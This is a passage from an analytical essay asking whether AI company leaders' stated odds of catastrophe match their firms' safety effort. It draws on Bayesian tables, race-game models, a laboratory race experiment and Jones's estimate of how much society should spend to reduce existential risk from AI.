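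Here, a correlation counts as positive if it is 0.5 or more, reversed if it is −0.5 or less, and weak if it is in between. If the leaders' words are unrelated to their budgets, all 120 possible orders of the five companies are equally likely. Of these, 27 give a positive correlation, 66 a weak one and 27 a reversed one. The chances in the other two rows of this table are invented for illustration.

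| Explanation | Chance of a positive result | Chance of a weak result | Chance of a reversed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and free to act | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Sincere but constrained | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Publicity | 22.5% | 55% | 22.5% |

If someone starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely, the prior of one-third cancels out, so the probability of the publicity explanation after a weak result is 55 / (35 + 50 + 55), or 39%. The other cells below come from the same calculation.

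| Explanation | Before | After a positive result | After a weak result | After a reversed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and free to act | 33% | 51% | 25% | 12% |
| Sincere but constrained | 33% | 30% | 36% | 35% |
| Publicity | 33% | 19% | 39% | 53% |

The actual correlation, 0.3, is weak. It lowers the probability that the leaders are sincere, whether free or constrained, from 67% to 61%. Even that drop may be too large, because 0.3 is near the top of the weak range, and sincere leaders would produce a correlation there more often than at −0.4. Someone more confident that sincerity would affect budgets might give free, sincere leaders an 80% chance of a positive result and an 18% chance of a weak one. They would then raise the probability that the statements are publicity to 45% instead of 39%.

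People who disagreed before would still disagree. A believer who gave the publicity explanation a 20% probability, and split the rest evenly between the other two explanations, would raise it to 24%, while a sceptic who started at 80% would move to 84%.

The choice of data matters more than the result. The winter index grades, which give a correlation of 0.6, would lower the probability of publicity to 19% instead of raising it to 39%. That difference comes entirely from xAI and Meta swapping places, which is too weak a basis for judging whether the five leaders are telling the truth.

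### If the worried leaders' companies do more

If leaders are sincere, we would expect a positive correlation, but companies that sell safety as a brand could also produce one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other firms access to an AI model. Those firms bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the seller can recover part of its safety spending through higher fees. Competition among the buyers generally raises the seller's investment in safety. Such a seller would have good commercial reasons to warn about AI and to spend on safety, whatever its chief executive believed.

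The brand explanation works best for harms that fall on the customer. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't leak account details, but it has little reason to pay extra for research on whether a later model might escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A correlation due to branding should therefore weaken once ordinary product safety is left out. The correlation is still about 0.3 when only the index's existential-safety grades are used, but those grades barely differ between companies, so this is a poor test.

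Another possibility is that the founders feared AI before they had a product, and that this fear led them both to talk about the danger and to pay people to work on it. Lovely's article in Obsolete supports this. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told him the founders' concern was usually genuine.

This is a kind of sincerity, but it may be out of date. Suppose a founder was frightened in 2015, hired 50 safety researchers and has since stopped worrying. If the researchers are still there and the founder still repeats the old figure to journalists, the company would rank high on both measures even though its leader no longer believed the odds. Amodei's public emphasis has shifted over time. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how well AI could turn out, partly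 to counter his reputation as a doomer. But his stated odds didn't fall afterwards, and in 2026 he became more alarmed, so he doesn't look like a founder who has stopped worrying.

### If the odds and the effort are unrelated

If leaders state odds of catastrophe for publicity, we should expect no particular relationship between those odds and safety spending. The same is true if companies are racing, because a leader's conduct then depends on what rivals do as well as on the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work this out for two companies that care only about profit in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

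In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced company passes the threshold, and the risk may grow as that company gets further ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

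The companies race when the danger is low enough, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and they hold back. In between, both patterns are stable because each company will do what it expects the other to do. Two pairs of leaders could therefore agree exactly about the danger, yet one pair could race while the other holds back.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down only to protect their profits, so a leader who slows down hasn't necessarily shown concern for humanity. But the model is about the speed of development, and its companies cannot pay to make safety advance faster. A leader who can pay for faster safety progress has one more way to act on a fear without falling behind.

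Position in the race matters too. In the cautious pattern, the company in front eventually pauses while the one behind keeps racing until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that, in a simplified race, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. They chose it frequently at every level of risk, and raising the maximum risk to the players themselves from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The stakes in a laboratory game are tiny compared with a real catastrophe, but this is some evidence that people who know about a danger don't reliably slow down for it.

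Undisclosed spending could hide a real relationship. If the true order of safety spending matched the leaders' odds exactly, but the proxy put the second company last because that company published nothing, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.4. An error that large is hard to believe for xAI, given the reports that its safety team has two or three people. Smaller errors are more plausible in the middle of the ranking, where Google DeepMind may do safety work that it doesn't let its researchers publish.

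Chance alone could also produce a weak correlation, given how few companies there are.

### If the worried leaders' companies do less

A negative correlation might reflect hypocrisy, because talk can replace action when it earns the same reward. In the earlier example, a company's reputation for caution is worth $100 million, so a $30 million safety programme pays for itself if the reputation depends on it. Suppose the chief executive's speeches secure $80 million of that reputation at no cost. The programme can then add only $20 million, so it loses $10 million, and a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will cut it. As a result, the leaders who speak most persuasively about the danger could run the smallest safety programmes.

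In the closest real case of words substituting for spending, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power and reportedly failed to deliver most of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites the team's closure as evidence that the competing companies mostly take a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risk. But words can substitute for spending only when the audience is satisfied with them. The index's reviewers weren't, since they gave xAI a failing grade despite Musk's warnings. Investors or recruits may be easier to satisfy.

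A negative correlation could also arise among completely honest leaders if their stated odds already account for their companies' safety work. Suppose the leaders of two companies both think advanced AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody worked on safety, and that safety work could remove at most half of that risk, or 10 percentage points. Company A does a little safety work and removes 2 points, so its leader states odds of 18%. Company B does much more and removes 8 points, so its leader states odds of 12%.

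| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger before safety work | 20% | 20% |
| Risk removed by safety work | 2 points | 8 points |
| Odds the leader states | 18% | 12% |

B's leader does four times as much and states lower odds, but both leaders started from the same belief and reported their conclusions accurately. An outsider who compared the two companies would find a perfect negative correlation and might conclude that A's leader was a hypocrite.

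One weakness of this explanation is that the leaders are usually estimating the risk to the whole world from any company's AI. If each company were equally likely to build the decisive system, the overall risk would be 15%, and both leaders should say so. They would give different figures only if each expected their own company to build it, or knew little about the other's safety work. People who run AI companies may well expect to build it themselves, so the explanation isn't far-fetched, but it needs that extra assumption.

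Expecting regulation can lower a leader's stated odds of catastrophe, just as safety work can. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed, but about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In Gan's milder version, the same rules lower the chance from 25% to 10%. Amodei's and Musk's latest figures are also 25% and 10%. Nothing suggests that Musk is counting on such rules, but two leaders could state these odds while agreeing about how dangerous unregulated AI would be.

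### Why Musk and Amodei may need different explanations

So far, each of the three explanations has covered all five leaders at once. This is convenient but unrealistic, because each leader could separately be free and sincere, constrained, or seeking publicity. Many of the 243 possible combinations could produce a correlation of 0.3.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that any particular leader was sincere. Google DeepMind ranks third on both measures, but Hassabis has so little control over the lab's budget that the match is almost no evidence of his sincerity. Meta's low rank on both is no better as evidence about Zuckerberg, because a leader who says little about catastrophe and does little to prevent it could be either unworried or keeping his worries to himself.

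Amodei states the highest odds of catastrophe, and his company, Anthropic, ranks first on safety effort. Sincerity, branding and a founder's old convictions could each produce that result, so the rankings don't show which explanation is right. Sacrifices that a brand-conscious company would avoid are more useful evidence. Gan notes that Anthropic's registration statement describes delaying releases and limiting early access to models so that safety measures could keep up. A company faces legal liability for false statements in such a filing, so it is better evidence than an essay. But the filing doesn't show how much the delays cost, and a company with a cautious brand would accept short ones.

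Musk shows the opposite pattern, stating high odds of catastrophe but making very little effort on safety. Racing from behind could explain this, and it would fit both the game and Fudenberg and Koh's model. But SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and a company that was cutting safety because it needed every chip to catch up would be unlikely to supply the competitor it was chasing.

He may have borrowed the number from Hinton without believing it very firmly. Or he may believe it but doubt that safety research would help. Someone who thinks AI will end up in charge whatever people do has no reason to pay for research on keeping it under control.

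A leader could also expect a catastrophe but not mind it enough to pay for prevention. Lovely reports that, according to several independent sources, Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone but dismisses efforts to prevent this as "speciesist", because he sees superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. Musk has said nothing of the kind, but Page's reported view shows why a leader's safety budget isn't enough to infer the odds they assign to catastrophe, since low spending could also mean they don't care about the outcome.

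### Whether any of them spends enough

Even a perfect rank correlation would not show whether any of the companies does enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Judging whether a company does enough requires an estimate of how much would be sufficient.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction over roughly the next ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, with diminishing returns after that. He values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in American safety regulation, and gives no weight to future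 generations.

With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is high because lives are worth so much compared with annual income. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, while American GDP per person is about $85,000 a year.

Jones checks the figure against the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He accepts that nobody knows whether that was the right amount, but it shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a fairly small chance of dying.

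His inputs are guesses, so he also ran the model 10 million times with different values. The extinction risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

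In Jones's model, the same words from a leader can also imply very different spending. If the risk is below about 0.24%, and Jones's other assumptions hold, the best amount to spend is nothing, but at 1% it is 15.8% of GDP, and Altman's "very low" could mean either level of risk. The exact number matters much less among high estimates. Solving Jones's equation with Musk's 10% gives about 40% of GDP, and Amodei's 25% gives about 48%, although neither leader's estimate is purely a chance of extinction. Amodei's estimate is two and a half times Musk's but justifies only about a fifth more spending. Two sincere leaders who are very worried might therefore spend similar shares, and a small error in measuring those shares could change which leader appears to spend more.

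*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches the even more demanding conclusion that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at odds as low as LeCun's. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, whereas Jones's is for a partial reduction, which is closer to what safety research can offer.

Actual spending is far below these figures. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Anthropic's safety research may use about $1.4 billion of computing power a year, by the earlier rough estimate. If all five companies spent that much, the total would be $7 billion, or about 2% of the $310 billion.

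It would be unfair to conclude that the leaders are insincere, because Jones calculates what a whole society should pay, and no company could pay that much. By You's estimate, Anthropic is spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on all its computing power and infrastructure, which is only about 13% of the $310 billion.

More importantly, a company receives very little of the benefit. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in total. If a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, the same reduction is worth $10 billion to its shareholders, about 1/3,400 of that total. Jones writes that the AI labs' actions have huge effects on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise address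 their cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes to governments. If a company's spending falls short of Jones's figure, that is therefore a much stronger argument for public spending than for calling its chief executive insincere.

Shareholders would still gain $10 billion from each percentage point cut from the chance of catastrophe, which gives a company some reason to spend on safety. A $1.4 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by 0.14 percentage points. A leader who put the odds at 25%, and thought another $5 billion would bring them down to 24%, should spend the money even if they cared only about the share price.

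It is unknown whether $5 billion would do that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Even so, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, cited by Gan, calls for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute is less than a fifth of that share, though the two shares don't cover quite the same things. The one-third rule is a judgement about priorities, and a sincere leader could reject it by arguing that safety research has too few good projects to absorb the money.
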